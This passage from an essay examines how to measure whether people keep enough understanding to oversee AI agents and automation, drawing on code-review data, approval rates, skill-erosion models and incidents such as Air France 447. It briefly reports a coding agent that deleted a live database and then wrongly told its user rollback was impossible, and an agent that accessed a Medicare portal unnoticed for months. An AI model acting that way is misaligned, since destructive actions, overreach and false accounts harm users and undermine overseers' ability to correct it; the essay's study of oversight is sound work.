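I wrote the third column, but Bodkin and colleagues give a similar warning. They write that stable values aren't evidence of good comprehension, changes don't prove bad comprehension, and no clear threshold separates the two. They would use the proxies to choose which work to audit more closely, by having the people responsible explain it to an independent examiner. The audits could then show whether the proxies predict anything. So far, they have collected only the review data, and most of the other proxies are untried.

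I expect interaction depth to be the most informative of the five, if someone reads the messages rather than just counting them. An engineer who tells an agent "the tests still fail, try again" might know nothing about the code. One who writes "you're resending before the bank's time limit, so we'd pay twice" shows that she understands the fault.

### More code than people can review

A study by He and colleagues followed a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and the company had no part in the analysis. Because the company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, the researchers regard its gains as an upper bound, not as typical of the industry.

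The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. The pull requests also became larger, and more of them contained new features or bug fixes, so developers hadn't just split the same work into smaller pieces. By the end, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Review also shifted from people to automated tools, and within months of the announcement the tools were covering more pull requests than people were. When people did review a pull request, they more often approved it without leaving a comment. The company judged its success by the number of merged pull requests, which none of these changes lowered.

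This looks much worse than the steady review rate in the open-source data, but the settings differ. Open-source maintainers accept code from strangers and have reason to review it, while this company had a target that rewarded merging. Its staff may have come to rely more on AI reviewers because they worked well, and an approval without comment may mean the reviewer found nothing wrong.

He and colleagues found no rise in reverts (changes that engineers later undo) or in fixes made after merging. This is reassuring about the quality of the code, but it is weaker evidence about understanding, because AI reviewers may have caught defects that people would otherwise have found, learning about the code as they did. If the company gave up human review, it could still catch the defects but lose the learning, and its revert rate wouldn't change until someone had to repair the code without AI.

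*The Substrate Collapse* (Wheeler, 2026) cites data from the analytics company Faros in which incidents per pull request tripled. Churn, the ratio of lines deleted to lines added in recently merged code, also rose steeply. Faros suggests that engineers may be redoing AI-written code that failed, tidying up old code, or returning sooner to code they were never happy with, but concedes that it can't tell from churn which explanation is right. Only the first would be a bad sign, and even that would be evidence of faulty code rather than a lack of understanding.

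### Approvals and interventions

Agents also leave records of how closely people supervise them. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, must approve each action unless they turn on automatic approval. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people use this setting. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. This rose to more than 40% among users with at least 750 sessions, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki.

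Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%, so looking only at approvals might give the misleading impression that people grow complacent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes these users as letting the agent work for long periods and stepping in when something seems unusual. This would be a sensible way to supervise an agent that is usually right, and better than approving every prompt out of fatigue.

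The rise in interruptions isn't strong evidence of good supervision either. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, so she has little need to interrupt. Once she turns on automatic approval, interrupting is the only way to stop the agent, so the rate could rise even if she pays less attention. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the tool enough to keep using it. Anthropic warns in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (reposted by The Greek Courier, 2026) that some users may simply be changing a default setting to suit their preferences.

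AI companies now publish similar measures of their own research. As Bodkin and colleagues report, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development as of August 2026, and at least collaborates on more than 90%. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. A person could do this without understanding the result. OpenAI has published how productive its researchers are, how fast they run experiments, how often agents succeed, and how often people have to intervene in tasks of different lengths. Neither company has said what value of any of these measures would make it slow down.

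Bodkin and colleagues consider the intervention rate the closest of these measures to understanding, but the rate can fall for several reasons. Suppose the engineer intervened in 10 of every 100 agent tasks last year and in 4 this year.

- The agent may have improved. If it went wrong in 20 tasks last year and 8 this year, and she noticed half of its errors each time, her interventions would fall from 10 to 4 without any change in her.
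- Her trust may have become better calibrated, meaning that it matches the agent's reliability more closely. Perhaps 6 of last year's interventions were unnecessary, and she has learned which of the agent's odd-looking habits are harmless.
- She may have lost understanding. If the agent still goes wrong in 20 tasks, she now notices only 4 of the errors and misses 16.

Her employer could tell the last explanation from the first by having someone else carefully check 50 of the tasks in which she didn't intervene. That person should find about two errors if the agent has improved, and about eight if she has stopped noticing errors. But eight errors could also mean that she still understands the service and has stopped looking, so the employer would have to show her the faulty tasks and ask what is wrong with them.

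Bodkin and colleagues also describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues that companies record, for each defect, its severity, how long it took to find, and how much human and automated review the code had received. These records would show whether lightly reviewed code causes more serious problems. However, the results come only after the damage is done, and they leave out defects that nobody has found yet.

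### The truck factor

Software teams have long used authorship to estimate who knows what. The truck factor is the number of developers who would have to leave (or be hit by a truck, hence the name) before a project was in serious trouble. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) describes a widely used algorithm by Avelino and colleagues for estimating this number. The algorithm identifies the experts on each file from who wrote and changed it, then removes the developer who is an expert on the most files. It repeats this until more than half of the files have no expert left, and the truck factor is the number of developers removed.

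Suppose the refund service has ten files, and our engineer is the only expert on six of them. If she leaves, more than half of the files have no expert, so the truck factor is one. Low truck factors are common. Wheeler cites a finding by Avelino and colleagues that about two-thirds of 133 popular projects had a truck factor of one or two.

Now suppose that an agent rewrites all ten files, and the engineer and two colleagues merge the changes after a quick look. If the algorithm credits the agent, the truck factor is one, and the contributor whose loss would cripple the project is the agent. If it credits whoever merged each file, and they merged three or four each, the truck factor is two, which looks like an improvement even if none of the three could explain the queue.

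Wheeler, an independent researcher, argues that authorship used to indicate knowledge because people generally had to write code to add it to a project, and writing it usually forced them to understand it for a while. Now a developer can merge an agent's code without understanding it. A developer may also understand a file well from reading it closely, even if her name appears nowhere in its history. Wheeler concludes that the truck factor and related measures are now invalid, and that reweighting the authorship record, such as by giving less credit for hasty merges, cannot fix them.

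The first half of this argument is convincing, but the conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a measure can be useful without being reliable in every case. Wheeler acknowledges that developers could always paste in code they didn't understand or forget what they had written. The truck factor was still informative. People who merge an agent's code may still know it better, on average, than colleagues who have never seen it. Researchers could measure how large that difference is, if it still exists, but Wheeler reports no new data. Some of the suggested corrections also use more than authorship. For example, how long someone spent reading a file is new information about what she might know, although it doesn't settle whether she understood it.

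Wheeler predicts that teams with a good truck factor but poor scores on comprehension tests will have trouble resolving incidents, and that the truck factor won't predict this. A large company could check by calculating the truck factor for 100 services, testing how well the engineers responsible for each service understand it, and recording how long they take to fix the next year's outages. If the truck factor predicts repair times as well as the tests do, Wheeler is wrong. The company would need to account for how much the agents help with repairs, since a good agent could hide the difference between teams with high and low test scores.

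### The stock-formation gap

Authorship records at least cover the same people before and after agents arrived. Usage records from AI companies cover far more people but start only when those people begin using the AI. Anthropic, for example, analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A session record can show what someone asked for and what the agent did, but not what that person could have done alone.

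Fan calls a broader version of this problem the "stock-formation gap". The stock is the skill that people already have and use when they work with AI. Formation is the process by which people acquire new skill. Usage records mostly capture the first and miss the second. In Fan's notation, *K*₀ is what a person can do unaided at the start and *K*₁ what she can do unaided after a period of using AI. The quantity of interest is

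Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀

and usage records contain neither term. The same engineer can belong on both sides of the gap, and her sessions might look alike whether she is using an old skill or forming a new one.

Fan also distinguishes the kind of help a tool is designed to give from the thinking its user does. A user may click passively through the hints of a tool that offers nothing more, or check every answer from a tool that gives complete ones. The product a company has bought therefore doesn't show how much thinking its staff do.

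The gap is easier to close where a platform has built-in tests. Fan describes a study by Rismanchian and colleagues of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problems that AI could solve. Their results rose in unsupervised work but fell on supervised tests of retention. Anyone who saw only the unsupervised results would have concluded that the students were learning more.

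General-purpose assistants have no such tests, so Fan proposes a "bridge study" that would connect the two kinds of evidence. Students would agree to share their records from ordinary coursework and take tests without AI on the same topics, at the start, soon after studying and again after a delay. Some questions would be new problems that test whether students can apply what they learned. Because the records alone would not show whether weaker students had chosen to delegate more, a separate experiment would randomly assign students to an AI that gives answers, one that gives hints, one that comments on their attempts or one that evaluates them. Fan expects the effects to be small in ordinary use and thinks the study would need thousands of participants.

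Fan's own pilot studies suggest that understanding is difficult to measure from transcripts. In one pilot, Fan tried to classify the thinking involved in job tasks from the main verb in each description. Two people who read the full descriptions agreed well with each other, but only moderately with the automatic method. In another pilot, 181 students scored much higher on assignments with AI available than on supervised exams without it, but assignments and exams differ in too many other ways for the gap to isolate AI's effect.

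An employer could run a small bridge study by comparing engineers' session records with their results on a fault-tracing test. Fan wants students to be able to opt out without penalty, and wants nobody to use their records to make important decisions about individuals. These safeguards would matter at least as much at work. Without them, engineers would have a good reason to ask their agents clever questions just to look good in the records.

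### The same habits with different results

Yao's paper is close to a bridge study because it links practice records to contests in which people can't use AI. It follows 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025 on Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete. Some also appear on the rosters of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) or the International Olympiad in Informatics, which ban AI and supervise their finals in person.

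Codeforces doesn't record whether anyone used AI, so Yao looked for patterns that AI use would probably produce. A person who submits an AI's solutions should solve more problems at the first attempt, need fewer attempts per problem, and make fewer quick retries after a failure, since she can't easily debug code she didn't write. Yao combined these three measures into a score called the "AI-prompt signature".

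Among users who weren't on the contest rosters, a signature one standard deviation stronger was associated with gaining about 18 fewer rating points, or 6% of the average gain. Yao found no clear relationship among users on the rosters. Among ICPC contestants who had started competing after AI coding tools appeared, those whose habits had shifted further towards the signature were on teams that solved slightly more problems, about 0.16 more per standard deviation, compared with an average of 4.8.

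Yao explains this by distinguishing people who let AI do their practice from people who use it to practise more effectively. Both groups leave similar records on Codeforces. The qualifying rounds for the supervised contests exclude most of the first group, so among those who qualify, the signature appears mainly in people whom AI has helped. If that is right, a manager who sees two engineers solve problems faster and with fewer retries can't tell from those records which of them is learning.

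The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is fragile. The habits didn't change abruptly when ChatGPT came out. People who had joined before either ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot, an earlier coding assistant, succeeded on their first attempt about as often as later joiners at the same stage of their careers. The difference between the newest users and the oldest was also largest on fairly hard problems, where AI was less likely to supply a correct answer. The signature may therefore reflect changes in how people practise that have little to do with AI. Yao did check whether the signature simply measures skill, and found that before AI was available, better programmers had slightly weaker signatures.

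The contrast between the two groups is also uncertain. More of the roster users had stopped practising and dropped out of the analysis. When Yao included less active people, a stronger signature was associated with smaller gains among roster users too. The ICPC result depends on 67 contestants from the AI era, each of whom shares a score with two teammates.

A software company could avoid the biggest weakness in Yao's data, because its systems can record which changes an agent wrote and what the engineer asked it to do. It would still need something like the supervised contest, where its engineers work without AI.

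## Outages, accidents and withdrawn systems

People sometimes lose their automation outside a planned test, because it breaks down or their employer stops using it. Someone then has to work out what is wrong, keep the work going by hand and get the system running again. Routine operation gives little sign of whether anyone can do these things, and a person who can do one may be unable to do another. If the refund service fails, the engineer might manage to pay customers by hand without knowing why it failed, or restart it without knowing why that helped.

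### An accounting firm that withdrew its software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) studies an accounting firm in Northern Europe. In 2008 the firm began using a program to manage clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, machinery and cars. These lose value over time, and the loss a company records in its own accounts can differ from the loss it reports for tax. Accountants have to keep track of the difference, because after a few years of neglect the books no longer match and the cause is hard to trace. The program tracked the difference and filled in the tax forms. The accountants remained legally responsible for the reports but came to submit them without much checking. They rarely opened the feature that explained the program's calculations.

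In 2015, managers withdrew the program because they wanted one system for all accounting. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to do much of the work in Excel. Some experienced accountants struggled, and they left out the entries that reconcile the two sets of figures until clients and the tax agency asked why the balance sheets didn't match. The firm had to call in consultants from the company that made the old program.

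One accountant with 15 years at the firm felt unsure how to do work she had once done by hand, which is deskilling. An earlier paper on the same firm, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), describes another who had never done the work without the program, which is never-skilling. The missing entries suggest a loss of comprehension, since the accountants hadn't realised that the program made these entries or that anyone needed to. They couldn't ask for that function when the firm chose features for the new system. One accountant recalled that people had discussed it as some "luxury feature" and left it out.

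The firm had made one accountant responsible for keeping the others up to date on the rules, but it only encouraged them to attend outside training and never tested them. That accountant disliked the decision to withdraw the program and left soon afterwards. The head of the unit knew the subject well and was surprised to find that her staff didn't. When she asked one of them where some figures in a tax report came from, the employee said the program's report.

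To recover their skills, the accountants looked up old cases in the program's offline records and worked backwards from its calculations. They studied tax law, solved example cases in workshops and wrote manuals. The managers now made training compulsory. The accountants' skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two years after the withdrawal.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues inferred these changes in skill from interviews, and only four of the people they interviewed had experienced the loss themselves. Nobody had tested the accountants before or after. The missing entries are stronger evidence, because they don't depend on how anyone remembers feeling, but the dates are uncertain. The 2023 paper says the firm used the program for seven years and questions arrived some months after the withdrawal. The 2018 paper says the firm used it for over a decade and the entries were missing for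 two years, but it also quotes an accountant who thought they had noticed after one year. The error may have gone undiscovered for anywhere from a few months to two years.

### Air France 447

The accountants had time to relearn their work, but pilots may have only a minute or two, as *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigator, shows. Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals probably blocked its airspeed probes. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilot at the controls raised the nose. The aircraft climbed steeply, lost speed and stalled, meaning that its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

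The trouble began with the pilot's poor handling of the aircraft. His inputs were too strong for that altitude, and his attempts to stop the aircraft rolling from side to side prolonged the motion. Pilots almost never fly by hand at cruising altitude, and BEA found that training didn't make up for this lack of practice.

The pilots also failed to understand what the aircraft was doing. None of them mentioned the stall warning. Lowering the nose gets an aircraft out of a stall, but the pilot flying mostly held it up. He may have believed they were going too fast, because he said, "I have the impression we have speed", and cut the engines back to idle. He had earlier set full thrust, which would have suited a stall. Better hand-flying might have prevented the stall, but once it began, even a highly skilled pilot would have needed to know to lower the nose.

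The instruments made this harder to work out. At times, pointers on the main display indicated that he should raise the nose. When the measured speed dropped very low, the computers rejected the readings that trigger the stall warning, so the warning stopped while the stall continued. If he lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back, so the right action seemed to set it off. BEA also found that other crews who had lost their speed readings had tended to dismiss the stall warning as false. So when people fail to diagnose a fault, it doesn't always mean that they knew less than they should have.

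It is also doubtful that the pilots had lost this understanding. The two copilots had practised for a stall only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at low altitude and with the warning expected. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite the erosion of pilots' skills as a key reason for some crashes, but this crew seems never to have had much skill in handling high-altitude stalls. The report's best evidence of decline concerns Air France pilots in general. An internal review after earlier events found a "notable loss" of general aeronautical knowledge. It also found that some long-haul pilots handled aircraft poorly.

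A simulator experiment could help show whether pilots fail to recover from a stall because they don't understand what is happening or because they lack the handling skill. Researchers could put pilots in an unexpected high-altitude stall and tell a random half of them, "You are stalling." If only the pilots who were told recovered, the main problem for the others would be diagnosing the stall. If neither group recovered, knowing about the stall would not be enough, and pilots would need practice in flying out of one.

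### Amazon's October 2025 outage

On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud business disrupted many websites and apps. The company's own account, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025), traces the fault to the automation that maintains the internet address of DynamoDB, a database that many other services depend on. One program draws up plans for where to send traffic, and several copies of another program apply them. A delayed copy applied an old plan over a newer one just as another copy was deleting old plans, which left DynamoDB with an empty address. The automation could not repair this, so engineers had to correct it by hand.

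| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | DynamoDB requests begin to fail |
| 12:38 am | Engineers identify the address record as the source |
| 2:25 am | Engineers have restored the address |
| 4:14 am | Engineers begin selective restarts of the system that manages Amazon's servers, which has become overloaded |
| 5:28 am | That system is in contact with all its servers again |
| 5:30 am | Some load balancers, which spread traffic between machines, begin dropping connections |
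| 6:52 am | Monitoring detects the load balancer problem |
| 9:36 am | Engineers turn off an automatic safeguard that has been removing healthy load balancers |

Amazon's engineers took 50 minutes to diagnose the first fault and another 107 to repair it. So Amazon still employed people who could find a rare fault in its automation and do the automation's job themselves. The overloaded server system is harder to judge, because Amazon says that engineers had no established recovery procedure for it and tried several remedies before the restarts. They must have understood the system well enough to improvise, but they had evidently never rehearsed this failure.

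The timeline doesn't show how many people could have diagnosed the fault. One engineer may have waited 45 minutes for someone to call her and then recognised it immediately, or twenty engineers may have had to learn how the address system worked during the outage. The fault had also broken some of the internal tools they needed. Nobody can say whether 50 minutes is slow without knowing how long Amazon's engineers would have taken to diagnose the same fault five years earlier.

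Corey Quinn, a consultant on cloud costs, argued in The Register at the time that Amazon had lost too many experienced engineers who would have known where to look for the fault. If he is right, this is a good example of an organisation losing comprehension when people leave. But the diagnosis could also have been slow because the fault was difficult. To test Quinn's explanation, Amazon would have to compare similar outages before and after the departures, or check whether teams that lost more people became slower at diagnosing faults.

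### When the AI goes away or causes the fault

Amazon's address automation followed fixed rules and was not an AI agent. The nearest thing to a large unplanned withdrawal of an AI assistant happened in Italy in 2023, when ChatGPT became unavailable after an order from the data protection authority. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of GitHub programmers in Italy with that of programmers in other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered.

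The programmers' recovery looks like a quick return of skill after heavy reliance on ChatGPT, but Italians also began using more tools to get around internet blocks, so some of the programmers may have recovered by regaining access to ChatGPT. An outage of an AI service raises the same problem, because people can switch to a rival. A company that wants to learn from the next outage should record who switched, who carried on without AI and who waited.

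If an agent causes the fault, people may also ask it what happened. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database and then told him that he couldn't restore it by rolling back to an earlier version. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Someone who knew less about databases, or trusted the agent more, might have given up. A wrong explanation from the agent can therefore lengthen the time to recovery.

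### The Medicare portal and late discovery

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, between one and three months later.

A delay of that length is alarming, but it is weak evidence about how well OpenAI's staff understood the agent, because people can only recognise a problem if a system records it and someone looks at the record. Even a researcher who could predict the agent's behaviour perfectly would have missed the access if no alert reached her and nobody read the logs. In that case, the company would need better monitoring rather than staff who knew more about the agent.

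The accounting firm's late discovery is much stronger evidence about understanding, because its accountants had the faulty balance sheets in front of them and didn't see that anything was missing. It would therefore help to split time to discovery into the time until the evidence exists, the time until someone looks at it, and the time that person takes to recognise the problem. Only the last depends mainly on understanding. A company could estimate it after an incident by mixing the relevant logs with ordinary ones and giving them to staff who haven't heard about the incident. If they spot the problem within minutes, the delay came from monitoring.

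Who discovered a fault also matters. If customers complain within an hour, the company's average detection time looks excellent even though none of its own staff noticed the fault. Averages for recent months also tend to be too low, because faults that take longer to find are not yet on the list. In September, for example, a company's list of August faults includes only those found in less than two months.

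### Timing a recovery

These cases suggest several things to time or count, each of which can mislead.

| Measure | From when to when | What else can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to discovery | From the start of the fault until someone recognises that something is wrong | Missing alerts, unread logs, complaints from outside |
| Time to diagnosis | From discovery until someone names a cause that proves correct | Broken tools, misleading instruments, help from an AI |
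| Time to manual operation | From the decision to work by hand until people do so acceptably | Missing passwords, too few staff |
| Time to restoration | From diagnosis until normal service resumes | Slow restarts, waiting for a supplier |
| People able to take over | A count of those who can do the work in the time available | Holidays, people who only manage it together |

The engineer might pay urgent refunds by hand an hour before she finds the faulty queue. The time she takes to pay those refunds and the time she takes to find the fault can therefore overlap, and adding them would count some minutes twice. A single "time to recovery" would also not show whether she or a new version of the agent had fixed the service.

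The time people have to respond to a failure matters as much as the time they need. The accounting firm survived errors that went undiscovered for months. On flight 447, BEA thought that only a very determined crew that understood the situation could perhaps have recovered after about 2:12, little more than a minute after the sustained stall warning began. An engineer who needs four hours to restart refunds by hand is fast enough if the company can tolerate a day without them, but not if the system is sending duplicate refunds every second.

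The average time taken to find a fault can mislead if it leaves out the people who never find it. Suppose five engineers each get two hours to diagnose the same fault. Three succeed, after 20, 30 and 40 minutes, and two fail. The average among those who succeeded is 30 minutes, and it would still be 30 if the engineer who took 30 minutes had failed too. It is better to report that three of the five found the fault within two hours and that the median time was 40 minutes, counting each failure as longer than two hours.

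The truck factor tries to estimate from authorship how many people are able to take over, but a company can measure this directly. Suppose three of eight engineers can run refunds by hand, and the company puts two of the eight on call each night at random. On 36% of nights, neither can run refunds by hand. Training one more engineer would lower that to 21%, and always having one of the original three on call would lower it to zero.

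### Failures that nobody reports

Published cases are a poor guide to how often people lose these abilities. If an engineer notices that an agent has broken something and fixes it by hand in ten minutes, nobody publishes a paper about it. Outsiders mostly hear about failures that affected many people or that an official body had to investigate, which makes human backup look worse than it is.

Companies also hide failures. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found the accounting case by luck, during interviews about automation in general, and note that firms are reluctant to disclose such losses because the losses harm their reputation. Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that removing an AI system doesn't restore the human ability it displaced, but has trouble finding evidence of what happens after a withdrawal. One example is a recruiting tool that Amazon dropped after finding it was biased against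 women. The bias is well documented, but there is almost no public information about whether three years of the tool's scores changed how recruiters judged applicants.

A bad response can go unnoticed when the incident ends safely. Before flight 447, crews on other flights had lost their speed readings and repeatedly failed to apply the proper procedure, but they landed safely. The airline, the manufacturer and the authorities thought they had the risk under control because a procedure existed and the aircraft had stayed close to their flight paths. Crews' reports were often too imprecise to reveal the problem. A company that investigates only its worst outages could miss similar repeated mistakes in smaller ones.

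### Practising without the AI

Planned drills avoid much of this selection, provided the company records every result. The company could set up a copy of the refund service with invented customers, turn off the agents and plant a fault. An observer would time how long the engineers take to notice the fault, name its cause and become able to pay refunds correctly by hand. Each engineer should sometimes do the drill alone, because a team's time may reflect its best member.

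The company could find out what slows people down with a test like the simulator test for pilots. Half of the engineers, chosen at random, would learn the cause at the start and only have to run and restore the service. If this group takes 30 minutes and the others take 90, diagnosis accounts for about an hour. Repeating the drill every six months, with new faults of similar difficulty, would show whether diagnosis or restoration is getting slower.

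New faults matter in drills because people learn what to expect. BEA criticised simulator sessions in which pilots largely knew which failure was coming, since these don't prepare them for the shock of a real one. Even unannounced inspections on board had a similar weakness, because crews knew what was expected and generally managed to behave accordingly. A company could use announced drills to find out who has the skill, and a few surprise drills to see how much worse people do without warning.

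Drills take working time, and drills on a live service can cause outages. They also improve the skills they measure, which most employers would welcome, but this makes it harder to measure how quickly those skills fade. A researcher could avoid this problem by testing different engineers after different lengths of time away from manual work, instead of testing the same people repeatedly.

Some companies may try to assess all this on paper. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, a proposal from the bank Santander's AI lab, give each role several risk scores before anyone automates it. The score for resilience is

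0.35 × recovery + 0.35 × adversarial + 0.30 × correlation

where each part runs from 0 to 1 and higher values mean more risk. Recovery covers whether people can fall back on manual work and how long the business can wait. The other parts cover the ability to detect new threats and the number of other automated systems that depend on this one. A company should keep the human role if the total reaches 0.70.

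It is useful to ask about manual work before the people who can do it have left, but one of the paper's own examples, a loan-approval role with no manual fallback, scores about 0.61 and so passes this check. Other checks in the protocol might still keep a person involved. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues chose the weights by expert judgement and applied them to simplified roles, so the scores don't measure how well anyone would cope. By default, the protocol lowers the resilience risk by 0.02 a year on the assumption that AI becomes more reliable. It counts fading knowledge under a separate score, but people have fewer occasions to work by hand when AI is more reliable, so their recovery may get slower. A company could replace the yes-or-no question about manual fallback with the result of its latest drill, such as "three of eight engineers restored refunds within four hours", and treat that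 result as out of date after a year.

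## Comprehension audits and how much understanding is enough

After a drill, the company may know that three of its eight engineers can restore refunds within four hours. It still has to decide whether that is enough. In January 2026 Lin and colleagues proposed a general standard, the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, which is the least a person must understand about a task for her oversight of an AI system to be real. Someone below the threshold can still press "approve" or "reject", but she has no good grounds for choosing between them. The threshold covers three capacities:

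- Verification is the ability to find errors in the AI's output, including errors that fluent wording hides. The engineer would notice that a change resends refunds before the bank's time limit.
- Reconstruction is the ability to work out how the parts of a task depend on one another, without the AI and under time pressure. She would trace the double payments back to the queue.
- Boundary awareness is the ability to recognise when to stop or call someone else. She would refuse to approve a change to payments if nobody knew how the bank handles late replies.

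Strength in one capacity can't make up for weakness in another, so an engineer who spots the double payments but can't trace them falls below the threshold.

The standard is lower than full manual skill. The engineer doesn't have to know how to write the refund service herself, and Lin and colleagues say that doctors don't need to be able to diagnose patients without AI. But one of the unaided checks they suggest for doctors is to list the possible diagnoses, which is a large part of diagnosis. So in medicine, the standard may require nearly as much skill as the old job did. In software, the gap between the two is larger, because someone can trace a fault through code that she couldn't have written.

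For software engineers, the checks Lin and colleagues suggest include explaining which conditions must always hold and diagnosing a planted bug. They don't give a passing score for any check and leave each institution to specify what its staff must know. If someone falls short, Lin and colleagues want the institution to change how people work with the AI, narrow that person's role, or give the responsibility to someone who can exercise it.

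### Whether oversight collapses at a threshold

Lin and colleagues rely on citations for their claim that oversight collapses abruptly at the threshold, but their three capacities give a reason to expect a steep fall. Suppose an engineer needs all three to handle an incident and has the same independent chance of managing each. If that chance is 90%, she handles 73% of incidents. At 70% she handles 34%, and at 50% only 13%. Her success rate falls faster than her understanding, but it doesn't collapse at any particular point.

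A deadline can cause a sudden drop in success. If the company can tolerate an hour of duplicate refunds, an engineer who slows from 55 minutes to 65 goes from succeeding to failing. But deadlines differ between incidents, so her success rate over a year would still fall gradually.

Several mathematical models from 2026 do contain tipping points. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, give the most specific one. They track people's capability, *H*, and the share of work that people delegate to AI, *D*, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

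rate of change of *H* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

The first term represents learning through practice and the second represents forgetting. The constant *ε*, set at 0.01, lets people learn a little even when they start with no capability. People delegate more when the AI's capability, *K*, exceeds their own and when others delegate. In simulations of 100 people, average human capability stays above 0.80 when *K* is below 0.80. It falls to 0.59 when *K* is 0.85 and to 0.16 when *K* is 0.90. Park and colleagues put the threshold at about 0.85.

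The evidence behind that number is thin. The paper estimates the forgetting rate in four fields by fitting it to one decline in each, so almost any decline would have fitted. One of those declines, the 17% from the Turkish mathematics trial, was a gap between two groups of students, not a fall in anyone's skill. For pilots, the paper treats a 38% failure rate as a 38% loss of capability, which assumes that nearly all the pilots would once have passed. It also fits the model to school test scores from 15 countries, but it uses internet adoption to represent delegation and acknowledges that this can't establish a cause.

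They estimate that GPT-4 reached the threshold in March 2023. No collapse has been documented since then, but this is only weak evidence against the model because a collapse could take many years.

Park and colleagues also write that even removing the AI completely can't restore a capability that has fallen almost to zero. But in their equation, people who start at zero and delegate nothing take only about twice as long to reach half of full capability as people who start at 10%. The accountants who lost their software recovered their skills in about two years, although some had once done the work by hand. Park and colleagues concede that current evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold, which they call a "model-derived hypothesis".

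Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, finds a different kind of tipping point by modelling people who copy more successful colleagues. Experts adopt AI only if AI-assisted work is worth more than their own. Once everyone relies on AI, people return to working alone only if AI-assisted work becomes worth much less than an expert's. This is because anyone who gives up AI starts with almost no skill and may switch back before relearning enough for others to copy them. With one set of values, people return when AI-assisted work is worth less than 32% of expert work, or less than 49% if they relearn twice as fast. A period of low AI prices could therefore leave a company relying on AI after prices have risen again.

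In this model, the point of return depends on how fast people relearn a skill, not how fast they lose it, so relearning time is worth measuring. But in the main version, Lambiotte assumes that the value of AI-assisted work doesn't depend on the user's skill. Under that assumption, an engineer who could catch the agent's errors would do no better than one who couldn't, so the model can't show how much understanding oversight requires.

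Other models don't locate such a point either. Jolakoski and colleagues find tipping points under some settings and gradual decline or improvement under others, and they call irreversible decline a hypothesis. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), people's initial skill and reliance determine where they end up, but the paper describes its formula for skill as a modelling choice. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) compares its model with measurements and finds that the best-measured part is the rate at which unused skills fade, with 189 data points from 53 studies. That rate can help an employer decide how often to retest people, but not what score they need.

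To look for a threshold, researchers could give the same planted faults to a few hundred engineers with a wide range of comprehension scores. If success dropped sharply below a certain score, and did so again with new faults, that would be good evidence for Lin and colleagues' claim.

### Working back from the errors that matter

An employer can set a pass mark without finding a natural threshold. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) start with an error that an organisation must detect. They then ask how well people must detect it when the usual automatic check is unavailable, and how long they must do so before help arrives.

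Suppose an automatic checker that examines the agents' changes could be unavailable for two weeks. The company expects four payment errors in that time and can tolerate one reaching customers, so its engineers must catch 75% of them. It might accept the engineers missing every misspelt label.

The engineers also need capability in reserve, because skills fade. In an example from Gan and Gan, staff lose 10% of their capability each period, and training takes four periods to take effect. The organisation then has to start with 1.37 times the capability it needs (1 ÷ 0.9³). It can't replace that reserve with a promise to retrain people once something goes wrong.

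Gan and Gan also show how a better checker can leave people less prepared for its failure. In their numerical illustration, an organisation with the most informative checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker is working, compared with 86.8% for one with the least informative. But the first organisation stops paying for routine practice, because its staff add so little when the checker is running. When the checker fails, its staff detect 21.5% of errors at first, compared with 75.0% at the other organisation. They could raise their detection rate to 50.6% by rejecting work more readily, but this would raise false alarms from 5% to 20%.

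These figures come from a model of an organisation that foresees the loss of skill and accepts it because practice costs more than it saves. Requiring its staff to be able to detect at least half of the errors during any interruption would raise its costs by about 15%. A company can compare a cost like that with the harm the requirement would prevent.

Di Santi and Florida suggest a simpler rule, that unaided performance shouldn't fall over time. It is easy to apply, but it would pass an engineer who was never good enough and fail one who had lost a little skill but still had more than she needed.

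Gan and Gan's method works only for errors that someone has thought of. An engineer who catches 75% of known payment errors may still be helpless when an agent makes a new kind of mistake, so an audit needs both a detection target and a test of how well she understands the service as a whole.

### Licences for reactor operators and pilots

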